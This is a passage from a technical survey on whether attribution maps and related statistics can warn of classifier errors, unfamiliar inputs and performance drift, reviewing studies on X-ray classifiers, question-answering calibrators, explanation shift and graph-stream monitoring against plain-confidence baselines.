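A hospital that uses a classifier has to decide whether to trust each prediction. Several methods compute a statistic from the attributions for one input and treat an unusual value as a sign that the prediction is wrong or that the input is unlike the training data. The model's own confidence is already available and takes much less computation, so an attribution statistic is worth computing only if it catches errors that low confidence misses.

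### Attribution-based confidence

One way to check a prediction is to change the input slightly and see whether the label survives. A photograph has too many pixels to try every change, and most changes wouldn't matter. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use attributions to choose which pixels to change. They compute an attribution $a_j$ for each feature $x_j$, for example by integrated gradients with a black baseline, and give the feature the probability

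$$P_j = \frac{|a_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |a_k/x_k|}.$$

They then make many copies of the input, setting features to the baseline value with these probabilities. The confidence score is the share of copies that keep the original label.

With a zero baseline, dividing a feature's integrated gradient by its value $x_j$ gives the average gradient along the path, which estimates how strongly the model's output responds to that feature. The estimate is good only if the output is close to linear in the feature, as Jha and colleagues assume.

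The score needs no labels, training data or second model. For a network trained on handwritten digits, 70% of ordinary digits scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing images and 26% of images from notMNIST, a set of printed letters. Flagging images that score 0.85 or lower would catch about four fifths of the clothing and three quarters of the letters, but it would also flag 30% of ordinary digits. When Jha and colleagues rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, the score fell along with accuracy.

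They also tested images altered to fool the network. In one example, a sticker on a photograph of a sailing boat changed the prediction to "banana", and masking the pixels with the highest attribution often restored the right label. Scores were low for most of the altered ImageNet photographs. The plots for these attacks don't compare the score with the network's ordinary confidence, so they don't show how much the extra computation helps.

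The score is more likely to expose a small shortcut than a large one. In the earlier picture of 4 × 4 cells, suppose each copy loses one cell, chosen at random with higher-attribution cells more likely to be picked. A model that relies on the tag loses it in every copy, so its label may change every time. A model that relies on the twelve background cells loses only a twelfth of its evidence and probably keeps its label, so it looks at least as trustworthy as a model that relies on the bird. A sound model that relies on the beak would also be flagged by a low score.

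### Unusual gradients on unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a network was trained on, such as a house number shown to a network that classifies animals and vehicles. *GAIA* (2023) does this with two scores computed from the gradients on a network's inner layers, the same gradients that Grad-CAM uses.

The zero-deflation score counts how many cells of an inner grid $A^k$ affect the class score $f$ at all:

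$$z_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big| ,$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. Unfamiliar images tend to have far fewer zero gradients than familiar ones, especially in deep layers. This resembles a concentration statistic, with spread-out gradients as the warning.

The channel-wise average score uses the average gradient on each grid, which is the grid's weight in Grad-CAM. Unfamiliar images produce more extreme averages. To widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, *GAIA* combines the log-probabilities of all classes instead of explaining only the predicted one. It then divides the size of the average gradient in the inner part of the network by the square root of the size of the average gradient at the last layer. For either score, *GAIA* takes the square root of the sum of squares over all grids to get one number per image.

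The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. Each figure is an average over four or five sets of unfamiliar images. Plain confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

| Familiar images and network | Plain confidence | Best competing method | Zero-deflation | Channel-wise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 50.6% | 26.4% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
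| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 46.3% | 37.1% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 82.8% | 74.5% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 81.3% | 66.1% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 77.0% | 32.2% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

Both scores did well on the small CIFAR images, but on ImageNet they did worse than ASH, a method that alters the network's activations. The ImageNet result for the channel-wise average also depends on the additions to Grad-CAM. When *GAIA* used only the predicted class, as an ordinary attribution map does, 71.0% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar and the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.79 for plain confidence.

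A later comparison was less favourable. *GradPCA* (2025) tested both scores on two ImageNet networks. On the one trained directly on ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.88 for the channel-wise average and 0.73 for zero-deflation. On a larger network first trained on a bigger image collection, the AUROCs were 0.47 and 0.69, so the channel-wise average did slightly worse than guessing. *GAIA* also reports poorer results on vision transformers.

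Other methods detect unfamiliar inputs from variation in gradients or outputs. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, observe that gradient directions are fairly consistent around a familiar input and conflict around an unfamiliar one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how a network's output changes when its weights vary. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this method had an AUROC of 0.85 on similar-looking unfamiliar images, while a method that compares inner activations with their nearest neighbours had 0.91. On very different images, the functional attribution method had 0.94 and the nearest-neighbour method 0.93.

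As with entropy, it isn't obvious in advance whether concentrated or dense attributions should count as a warning. Jha and colleagues observe that wrong decisions on unfamiliar and altered inputs often depend on a few features with high attribution, while the zero-deflation score treats dense gradients as the warning. The two observations concern different layers and can both be right.

### Why a familiar shortcut looks normal

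These detectors flag inputs that the network processes in an unusual way. But the network may process an input with a familiar shortcut in the usual way, even if everything else about the input is new. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "waterbird" from the animal and the background, and turns the sum $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A waterbird counts as $+a$, a landbird as $-a$, any other object as 0, and water as $+b$. The table compares a model that relies mostly on the background ($a=1$, $b=5$) with one that relies mostly on the bird ($a=5$, $b=1$).

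| Picture | Relies mostly on background | Relies mostly on bird |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 99.8% waterbird | 99.8% waterbird |
| Boat on water | 99.3% waterbird | 73.1% waterbird |
| Landbird on water | 98.2% waterbird | 98.2% landbird |

The sound model becomes less confident when given a boat, but the shortcut model's confidence barely changes. Attribution doesn't reveal the shortcut model either. For a waterbird on water, five sixths of its attribution lies on the background and one sixth on the bird. For a landbird on water, the bird's contribution becomes negative but stays the same size. A statistic that discards signs, such as entropy or the Gini index, is therefore identical for the right prediction and the wrong one.

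Ming, Yin and Li tested this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), using a detector based on the network's class scores. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each kind of bird appeared in its usual surroundings, then tested the networks on landscapes without birds. Under the criterion used in the *GAIA* table, the detector accepted 59.9%, 74.2% and 74.4% of the landscapes as familiar, respectively. The networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

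The rise from 59.9% to 74.4% is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 12 points. The contrast with unrelated images is clearer. At the 70% setting, two detectors that use inner activations missed less than 1% of unrelated images, such as house numbers, but 58% and 69% of the landscapes. Attribution-based detectors, which Ming and colleagues didn't test, would probably have the same difficulty, because a shortcut model's map of an empty lake highlights the water, as its maps of waterbirds do.

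### Errors on chest X-rays from other hospitals

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) is the most direct test of whether attribution maps reveal individual errors. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated 303,768 decisions per network on images from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. When a network predicted a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, so there were many errors to detect.

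Their statistic is anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the picture that the region covers}}.$$

Enrichment is the share of attribution inside a region divided by the share of the picture that the region covers. A segmentation network draws the region. Enrichment is 1 for an even map, and 1.5 if a region covering 60% of the picture holds 90% of the attribution. Unlike entropy, it depends on where the attribution is, so it should fall when a network relies on a tag in the corner.

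They compared enrichment with the margin, which is how far the network's output for a finding exceeds the threshold for reporting it. An AUROC above 0.5 means correct findings tend to score higher than false ones. They also added enrichment to an error detector that already used the margin and the prediction's stability under small changes to the image. They fitted the detector on labelled NIH decisions. The gain is the change in the detector's AUROC when enrichment is added.

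| X-rays from | DenseNet, enrichment | DenseNet, margin | DenseNet, gain | Transformer, enrichment | Transformer, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Adding enrichment made DenseNet's detector worse in Hanoi because the detector had learned from the NIH data to rate predictions as more likely to be wrong when their maps were more concentrated on the chest. Such predictions were slightly more often wrong at the NIH, once margin and stability were taken into account, but more often right in Hanoi. Refitting the detector on labelled Hanoi data corrected the direction of this relation, but the gain was only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero.

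Even the 0.618 in Hanoi mostly reflects which diseases the network reported, because some diseases have both higher enrichment and fewer false findings. Within single diseases, DenseNet's enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 comparisons, and the transformer's in none of 23. LIME and SHAP maps gave no better results overall, so the failure isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

By contrast, DenseNet's maps were more concentrated on the chest when it missed a disease than when it correctly reported none, probably because the evidence in many missed cases fell just below the threshold. The margin captures most of this effect. After Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on local data, enrichment did improve the detection of missed diseases, by 0.03 to 0.05 at Stanford for the two networks and by 0.02 in Hanoi for DenseNet, but these gains depended on labelled errors from the new hospital.

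There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from some Grad-CAM maps. In a network like DenseNet, the last step averages each inner grid $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells and adds the averages with weights $w_k$. The class score is therefore

$$f = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}.$$

$m$ is, up to a constant factor, the Grad-CAM map before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The map only shows how the score is spread over the image, so any new information it provides about an error must come from the arrangement of the cells.

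Entropy was a poor predictor in a related task. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues revealed ImageNet photographs to a vision transformer in up to ten steps, starting with the region of highest attention in its attention map. This map shows how much the network's summary of the image draws on each patch. They recorded when the network first gave the right label, and expected photographs with low-entropy maps to need fewer steps. The relation was in that direction but slight, and they concluded that entropy doesn't reliably predict how much of an image the network needs. Some photographs with compact maps needed many steps, perhaps because the surroundings helped to identify the object, and some with diffuse maps needed few. Photographs that needed few steps tended to be those the network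 classified most confidently when it saw the whole image.

### Calibrators trained on labelled errors

Attributions have been more useful as inputs to a second model that learns to recognise errors. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, built such a model, called a calibrator, for a language model that answers questions about a passage. They computed LIME or SHAP attributions for each word and summed them by type of word, for example over all proper nouns in the question. A language model is more likely to answer wrongly when the names in a question have little influence on its answer. They then trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on these totals, the model's confidence and other features of the text to predict whether each answer was correct.

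The language model was trained on the SQuAD dataset, and Ye and Durrett applied it to three other datasets. They labelled 500 answers from each as right or wrong to train the calibrator. To evaluate the calibrator, they let the model answer only the questions with the highest scores and plotted answer quality against the share of questions answered. The table gives the area under this curve, where higher is better.

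| Dataset | Plain confidence | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Attributions helped most on the first dataset, where each passage ends with an added sentence that resembles the question and contains a wrong answer. A model that relies on word overlap as a shortcut chooses that answer. This suggests that attributions can identify errors caused by a shortcut, but the calibrator had been trained on hundreds of labelled answers to this kind of passage. When Ye and Durrett applied it to HotpotQA without retraining, it scored 71.4, worse than plain confidence. Calibrators transferred better between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, beating plain confidence by just over one point in each direction.

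In *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) connect calibration with attribution entropy. They trained question-answering models on additional questions and answers that larger language models had written by varying existing ones. The resulting models had much lower attribution entropy and were easier to calibrate, meaning that a random forest trained on 500 labelled predictions did better. Low entropy therefore didn't replace the labels. The extra training data may also have caused both changes, as the learning rate may have in the study by Barsbey and colleagues.

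A second measure of concise attribution was less consistent. Sachdeva and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring words in the passage and measured how well the model retained confidence in its answer. Averaged over six datasets, the original model scored 0.51 to 0.52, depending on the attribution method. The score rose to 0.56 to 0.57 with added data from one language model but fell to 0.47 to 0.48 with data from another. They still report better calibration for the augmented models as a group.

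Another approach compares the attributions of two models. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked the language model Qwen 2.5 7B to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, state its confidence and rank the five most important features. They compared this ranking with SHAP attributions for XGBoost, a model made of decision trees that they had trained on the same task. With $\tau$ for Kendall's rank correlation, their disagreement score is

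$$\text{ADS} = 1 - \tau(R_{\text{XGBoost}}, R_{\text{LLM}}),$$

which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones.

Given four solved examples, Qwen was right for 68.3% of 300 patients, but its stated confidence was about 94% for nearly all of them. Dasula and colleagues trained calibrators to predict whether Qwen was right, using the disagreement score, other measures of overlap between the rankings, and both models' confidence. The calibrator that best separated right from wrong predictions, also an XGBoost model, cut calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080 and reached an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence.

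The drop in calibration error is weak evidence that the calibrator can identify mistakes, since reporting 68.3% for every patient would reduce the error to zero without identifying any. Logistic regression, a simpler calibrator, had a lower error of 0.043 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The XGBoost calibrator's AUROC of 0.71 shows that it learned something about individual patients, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this came from attributions. Qwen's accuracy was 54%, 74% and 65% for patients on whom XGBoost had low, medium and high confidence, and a tree-based calibrator can learn such a pattern from confidence alone.

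Qwen's feature rankings are also self-reports rather than measurements of its reasoning. When Dasula and colleagues put XGBoost's top features into the prompt without solved examples, the overlap between Qwen's rankings and XGBoost's rose from 0.15 to 0.66, but Qwen's accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. Qwen had mostly repeated the features without changing its predictions.

All of these calibrators learned from labelled errors, so they aren't label-free warnings. They may still reduce the number of labels a developer needs, since Ye and Durrett's calibrator beat plain confidence with only 100 labelled answers.

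### Poor calibration can distort the map

The relation between calibration and attribution also runs the other way. LIME, SHAP and occlusion compute attributions from a model's confidence on masked inputs, so they inherit any errors in that confidence. This adds to the missingness bias described earlier. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, work out the effect for the importance of a set of features $S$ over a whole dataset. They define importance as the reduction in average loss when the model sees $S$ instead of a fully masked input, and prove that, for the usual training loss,

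$$\text{importance}(S) = \text{baseline bias} + I(f_S; Y) - \text{CE}(f_S).$$

The baseline bias is the same for every $S$. $I(f_S; Y)$ is the information the model's output carries about the label when only $S$ is visible, and $\text{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error of that output, measured as a divergence between probabilities. Suppose the output carries 0.30 units of information when only the bird is visible and the same amount when only the background is visible, but its calibration error is 0.05 with the bird and 0.25 with the background. The bird then appears 0.20 units more important, although both are equally informative.

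Errors of this size do occur. Decker and colleagues blacked out parts of ImageNet photographs and measured the largest calibration error at any level of masking. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant chosen on labelled images. Their method, ReCalX, chooses a separate constant for each level of masking.

| Network | No correction | One constant | Constant per masking level |
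|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

For the vision transformer, the usual remedy made matters worse, so good calibration on complete images doesn't guarantee it on masked ones.

Their theorem about maps of single inputs is weaker. If $\phi$ is the actual map of $d$ features and $\phi^*$ the map that a perfectly calibrated model would give, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

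$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \le 2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)} .$$

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that poor calibration distorts a given map. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side can never exceed 4. For 95% probability, the last term of the limit alone is 4.9, so the theorem doesn't constrain these values.

The experiments are better evidence. Correcting the confidence made maps from LIME, SHAP and feature ablation more stable under small input changes on all four networks. For DenseNet121 with SHAP, the average change in the map fell from 1.47 to 1.13. In the workshop version, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), maps made after the correction also agreed better with the regions that people consider important.

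Calibration can change attribution entropy even when the model's decisions stay the same. Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a score of 4, hiding patch A lowers the score to 0, and hiding patch B lowers it to 3. As probabilities, these scores are 98%, 50% and 95%, so occlusion gives patch A 94% of the attribution and the map has an entropy of 0.32 bits. If a developer halves all the scores to correct overconfidence, the probabilities become 88%, 50% and 82%. Patch A's share falls to 86% and the entropy rises to 0.59 bits, although the model's scores still depend on the two patches in the same proportions.

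An odd map from a masking method may come from poor calibration rather than a shortcut. With about 200 labelled images, which don't have to include known failures, a developer can correct the model's confidence at each level of masking and recompute the map. If the oddity disappears, poor calibration probably caused it. The model may still have learned a shortcut even if the corrected map looks ordinary, because rescaling its scores doesn't change the features it relies on.

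## Attribution drift as a warning in deployed models

Attribution drift is a change over time in the attributions of a fixed model. Deployed models are usually fixed, but their input data keep changing, and labels for the new data may arrive late or never. Developers can still compute attributions for each new batch and compare them with those from a reference period in which the model worked well. Attribution drift is a useful warning only if it accompanies or precedes a loss of accuracy and doesn't also occur whenever the data merely look different.

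### Explanation shift

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) define an explanation shift as a difference between the distributions of a model's attributions on reference data and on new data. To measure it without labels for the new data, they compute attributions such as SHAP values for both sets and train a second classifier to tell from the attributions alone which set a case came from. This classifier's AUROC on cases it wasn't trained on measures the size of the shift, and 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights show which features' attributions have changed.

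In one experiment, a model was trained to predict income on Californian data from 2014 and applied to data from 2018. Attributions shifted least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the main difference was in the attributions to place of birth.

A feature that the model doesn't use gets zero attribution, so changes in it cause no alarm. Mougan and colleagues count this as an advantage over comparing the inputs themselves. But when a model relies on a shortcut, the feature it doesn't use may be the core feature. Suppose a model diagnoses disease from a hospital tag and ignores the lesions, and half of all patients are sick. If the hospital starts to tag the healthy scans instead of the diseased ones, every diagnosis will be wrong. Yet the tag appears as often as before and gets the same attributions, so there is no explanation shift. Comparing the inputs could reveal that tags and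 lesions no longer occur together.

Mougan and colleagues note that neither comparison can detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and labels. They also give an example of a harmless shift, in which a model correctly predicts $x_1 + x_2$. In training, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The attribution of $x_1$, measured from its training average of 0.5, lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in training and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the new data. The second classifier could separate the two periods perfectly, even though the model's predictions are still correct.

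*Explanation Shift* therefore cautions that its method can't predict a loss of performance, though an earlier version's abstract had called it potentially a better indicator of performance changes than existing techniques. The experiments test how well the method tracks the size of a shift. When the correlation between two simulated features was gradually increased, the method's output had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, and a comparison of the model's predictions had 0.97. When people from a social group missing from the training data were gradually added, a standard statistical test on the inputs did as well as explanation shift, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 respectively.

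### Drift in a stream of graphs

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) asked in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* whether attributions change before a model fails, and by how much. Their model classifies graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Each simulated graph has 25 nodes, including two groups of seven called A and B. Dense connections within a group mark a graph as positive, and 35% of the positive graphs have them only in B.

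Each run has 130 steps with 64 new graphs per step. Szandala and Raczkowski trained the classifier and an explainer, which gives every edge a score between 0 and 1, on the first 22 steps. They used the next 23 steps for calibration and kept both networks frozen from then on. In the gradual forms of drift, the evidence in A erodes between steps 55 and 79, and the evidence in B between steps 91 and 115.

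Comparing the scores edge by edge doesn't work if nodes come and go or their numbering is arbitrary. Randomly renumbering the nodes changed an edge-by-edge statistic by 0.69 although the graphs were the same. Edges were therefore sorted into about ten roles according to how many connections their two end nodes have. Renumbering does not change these roles.

Let $m_t(r)$ be the total score on edges of role $r$, averaged over the graphs at step $t$, and $\varphi_{\text{ref}}(r)$ the average number of such edges per graph in the reference period. The importance of the role is

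$$c_t(r) = \frac{m_t(r)}{\max(\varphi_{\text{ref}}(r),\, \varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first of two drift statistics, the mass channel, measures how much importance the set $K$ of the six most important reference roles has lost:

$$D_{\text{mass}}(t) = \frac{\sum_{r \in K} c_{\text{ref}}(r) - \sum_{r \in K} c_t(r)}{\sum_{r \in K} c_{\text{ref}}(r)}.$$

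The distributional channel rescales the importances to sum to one, $p_t(r) = c_t(r)/\sum_{r'} c_t(r')$, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between $p_t$ and the reference profile. This is the same distance as in the first section, computed over roles instead of cells.

If every role loses 30% of its importance, the mass channel rises to 0.3 and the distributional channel stays at 0. If importance moves from one role in $K$ to another, only the distributional channel rises.

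They defined failure as a loss of conformal coverage. A conformal predictor returns a set of labels instead of a single one. Calibration computes, for each of $n$ labelled graphs, one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these values, so with 99 graphs and $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the 90th smallest. For a new graph, the set contains every label whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$. As long as new graphs resemble the calibration graphs, the sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct label. It can fall before accuracy does, because a model may become less sure of correct labels before it starts to choose wrong ones.

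The same change detector runs on the drift statistics and on the shortfall in coverage. It adds up how far a signal exceeds its normal level, minus a tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The lead is the number of steps from the alarm to the failure of coverage, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the failure. Measuring coverage requires labels, but after calibration the researchers used labels only to evaluate the alarms.

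Before the main experiment, they registered predictions for six kinds of drift and added covariate drift as a control. They ran each one 30 times with different random seeds. In the last column, an alarm from either channel counts.

| Drift | What changes | Prediction for mass channel | Median lead, mass channel | Runs with a lead, mass channel | Median lead, either channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
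| Thinning | Connections within A become sparser | Lead | +9 | 70% | +14.5 |
| Node removal | A's nodes disappear | Lead | +13 | 93% | +13 |
| Node addition | A's connections run through other nodes | Lead | −14 | 7% | +8.5 |
| Mix | A's nodes disappear and irrelevant connections appear | Lead | +8 | 70% | +8 |
| Knockout | A and B collapse together | No lead | −1 | 3% | 0 |
| Harmless change | Irrelevant connections appear | No alarm | No alarm | – | 1 false alarm in 10 held-out runs |
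| Covariate drift | Connections become denser everywhere | No alarm despite harm | No alarm | – | Alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

Five of the six registered predictions held for the mass channel. Under node addition, the rerouted connections fell into the same roles as the old ones, so the total hardly changed until after coverage had failed. Szandala and Raczkowski added the distributional channel after seeing this, and chose its threshold using 20 of the harmless runs. Its lead of 8.5 steps therefore shows that the repair worked, but doesn't confirm a prediction. Under covariate drift, coverage failed in all 30 runs, but the mass channel raised no alarm because the model's reliance on A and B didn't change.

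A monitor that uses no attributions did at least as well on this stream. It compares the nodes' current number of connections with their number in the reference period. With each monitor set to the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms in the harmless runs, this monitor's median lead was 8 steps across all 150 harmful runs, compared with 3 for the mass channel and 5 for the two channels together. Its lead was 22 steps under node addition, and it raised an alarm in every run with covariate drift. An edge-by-edge attribution statistic had a lead of 25 steps under node addition, but it is valid only while the node numbering stays fixed.

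The mass channel responds more specifically to changes in what the model uses than the comparison of connections does. At the default threshold, the comparison of connections raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs, while the mass channel raised none. With only thirty harmless runs, the mass channel's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10% per run.

### Why a lead needs a second sufficient feature

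An alarm can come early only if what the model relies on changes before its predictions do. In the simulation, either A or B is enough to recognise a positive graph. As A erodes, the attribution moves to B while the predictions stay correct. The predictions fail only once B erodes too, so the alarm's lead time comes from the interval between the shift in attribution and that failure.

To check whether a model has such a fallback, Szandala and Raczkowski deleted A from the reference graphs and measured the remaining accuracy. Of 30 models, 18 scored above the preset threshold of 0.96. For these models, the median lead of the mass channel was 29 steps under node removal, 20.5 under thinning and 14 under the mix. For the other 12, the median lead across these kinds of drift was −3.5 steps. Passing the threshold was less necessary under node removal, where, judging by the reported percentages,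 about ten of those 12 models still gave a lead, perhaps because a model just below the threshold has a nearly adequate fallback.

The lead was also longer in runs where more time passed between the start of the drift and the coverage failure, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This correlation is partly true by construction, because both intervals end at the same failure.

An early alarm indicates that the model has lost one of its two sources of evidence, A, which may or may not lead to errors later. Every simulated drift that eroded A also eroded B, the other source. If B had stayed intact, the same alarm would have gone off and the model would have kept working.

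A model that relies on one shortcut and has no fallback has no such interval. If the hospital tag disappears, the attribution and the predictions change together, as in the knockout runs. If the tag remains but no longer indicates disease, the attribution may not change at all. If the model can fall back on the lesion, losing the tag moves attribution there, so the alarm goes off just when the model has stopped relying on the shortcut. The monitor doesn't reveal the shortcut during the reference period in any of these cases, because reliance on the tag is part of the baseline.

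Testing whether a model can fall back on other features requires labels and knowledge of which feature will erode. A developer who has both can remove the suspected shortcut from labelled reference data and measure the remaining accuracy. This shows how much the model depends on the shortcut, without any monitoring.

The lead time also depends on the attribution method. In a smaller test with ten runs per method, the trained explainer had a median lead of 24.5 steps and a gradient-based score had 22. A score based on which edges change the prediction when deleted came 7 steps too late, because it moves with the predictions.

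### Bitcoin transactions

Szandala and Raczkowski also used Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions that people have labelled as licit or illicit. Each input is a transaction together with its neighbours in the payment network. In one experiment, they removed the best-connected neighbours, then gave illicit transactions the features of licit ones. They measured harm by accuracy because the conformal predictor had become useless. Its threshold was so high that it never excluded the illicit class.

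The mass channel raised an alarm in all 15 runs with drift, with a median lead of 27 steps, and in none of the 15 runs without it. Other monitors had leads of 30 to 32 steps at their default thresholds, with false alarms in two or three of the 15 control runs. These leads are little evidence that the monitors can forecast, because the researchers chose when each change would begin. The monitors detected the removal of neighbours, which doesn't cause illicit transactions to imitate licit ones. The imitation followed because the experiment included it.

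The dataset also contains a real event, the shutdown of a darknet market. No label-free monitor warned of it in any of 15 runs. With one conformal threshold for both classes, coverage of illicit transactions fell from 68% in the calibration period to 8% after the shutdown, while overall coverage rose from 90% to 93%. The overall figure hid the failure in the small illicit class, just as average accuracy hides poor worst-group accuracy. Attribution on the reference roles increased, so the mass channel moved in the direction considered healthy.

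### Stable top features and failing models

Many monitoring tools check whether the most important features are still the same, a simpler statistic than either of these studies uses. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, show that this check can miss large losses in performance. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on tabular data, added noise to the test inputs and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. The table shows some of their results, with the AUROC of each model's own predictions.

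| Data, noise and model | AUROC before and after | Top five features still in the top five | Top five positions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian, random forest | 0.947, 0.846 | 5 | 5 |
| Consumer spending, uniform, XGBoost | 0.854, 0.795 | 5 | 5 |
| Crime in communities, uniform, XGBoost | 0.894, 0.814 | 4 | 1 |
| German credit, Gaussian, random forest | 0.757, 0.757 | 5 | 5 |

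In the first two rows, the model became much worse while its five most important features stayed in the same order. Another experiment used COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Strong drift in age and race raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the drift. But a top-five ranking discards most of the information in the attributions, and the classifier that Mougan and colleagues train on whole distributions might have detected some of these changes.

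FMMO (Framework for Model Monitoring and Observability) tracks four signals and raises an alert if any of them crosses its threshold. The signals are the SHAP ranking, the ranking from a small decision tree trained to imitate the model, a classifier that tries to distinguish new inputs from reference inputs, and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence.

The method raised an alert in all 22 combinations of data, drift and model in the main results, including the German credit example, where the AUROC didn't change. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for missed drift and didn't test for false alarms, so an alarm that always goes off would have achieved the same result. The decision tree is a likely source of false alarms, because retraining a small tree on a new sample can change its top features even without drift.

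The confidence-based estimate was better at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones in the cases described. It raised an alert when the AUROC of a random forest on the crime data fell from 0.90 to 0.81, but not when the AUROC of a random forest on the consumer data stayed at 0.87. The input classifier raised an alert in the consumer case.

### Estimating accuracy without attributions

Any attribution statistic meant to warn of falling accuracy should be compared with accuracy estimates that use only the model's outputs. By the earlier impossibility argument, these estimates can't be right for every kind of shift, but they take little compute and are often accurate.

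Average thresholded confidence, the estimator of Garg and colleagues, uses labelled data from the old distribution to find a confidence threshold $t$ such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy:

$$P_{\text{old}}(\text{confidence} > t) = \text{accuracy on old data}, \qquad \text{estimate} = P_{\text{new}}(\text{confidence} > t).$$

If a model was right on 90% of the old cases, and 90% of all the old cases had a confidence above 0.8, but only 75% of the new cases do, its estimated accuracy on the new cases is 75%. One version measures confidence by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, after calibration on the old data. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet and 4.9 points on corrupted images. The average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points when the new images contained subpopulations missing from the training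 data.

The estimator can detect a failing shortcut if the model also relies on the core feature. In the toy problem mentioned earlier, the model makes errors only on cases where the two features conflict, and these are also the only cases with low confidence. If conflicts become twice as common, both the errors and the low-confidence cases double, so the estimate stays correct. The proof requires the model to give the core feature positive weight. A model that uses only the shortcut is equally confident in every case, so its estimated accuracy doesn't change when the shortcut fails. Both this estimator and an early attribution alarm therefore depend on a second feature that influences the model.

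Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, use gradients with respect to the weights of the last layer, not the input. They label each new input with the model's own prediction if its confidence is above 0.5, and with a random class otherwise. Their score is the size of the gradient of the average training loss on these labels. For a single input with inner activations $h$, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is

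$$(p_k - y_k)\,h,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the assigned class and 0 otherwise. A confident prediction used as its own label gives a small gradient, while a random label usually gives a large one.

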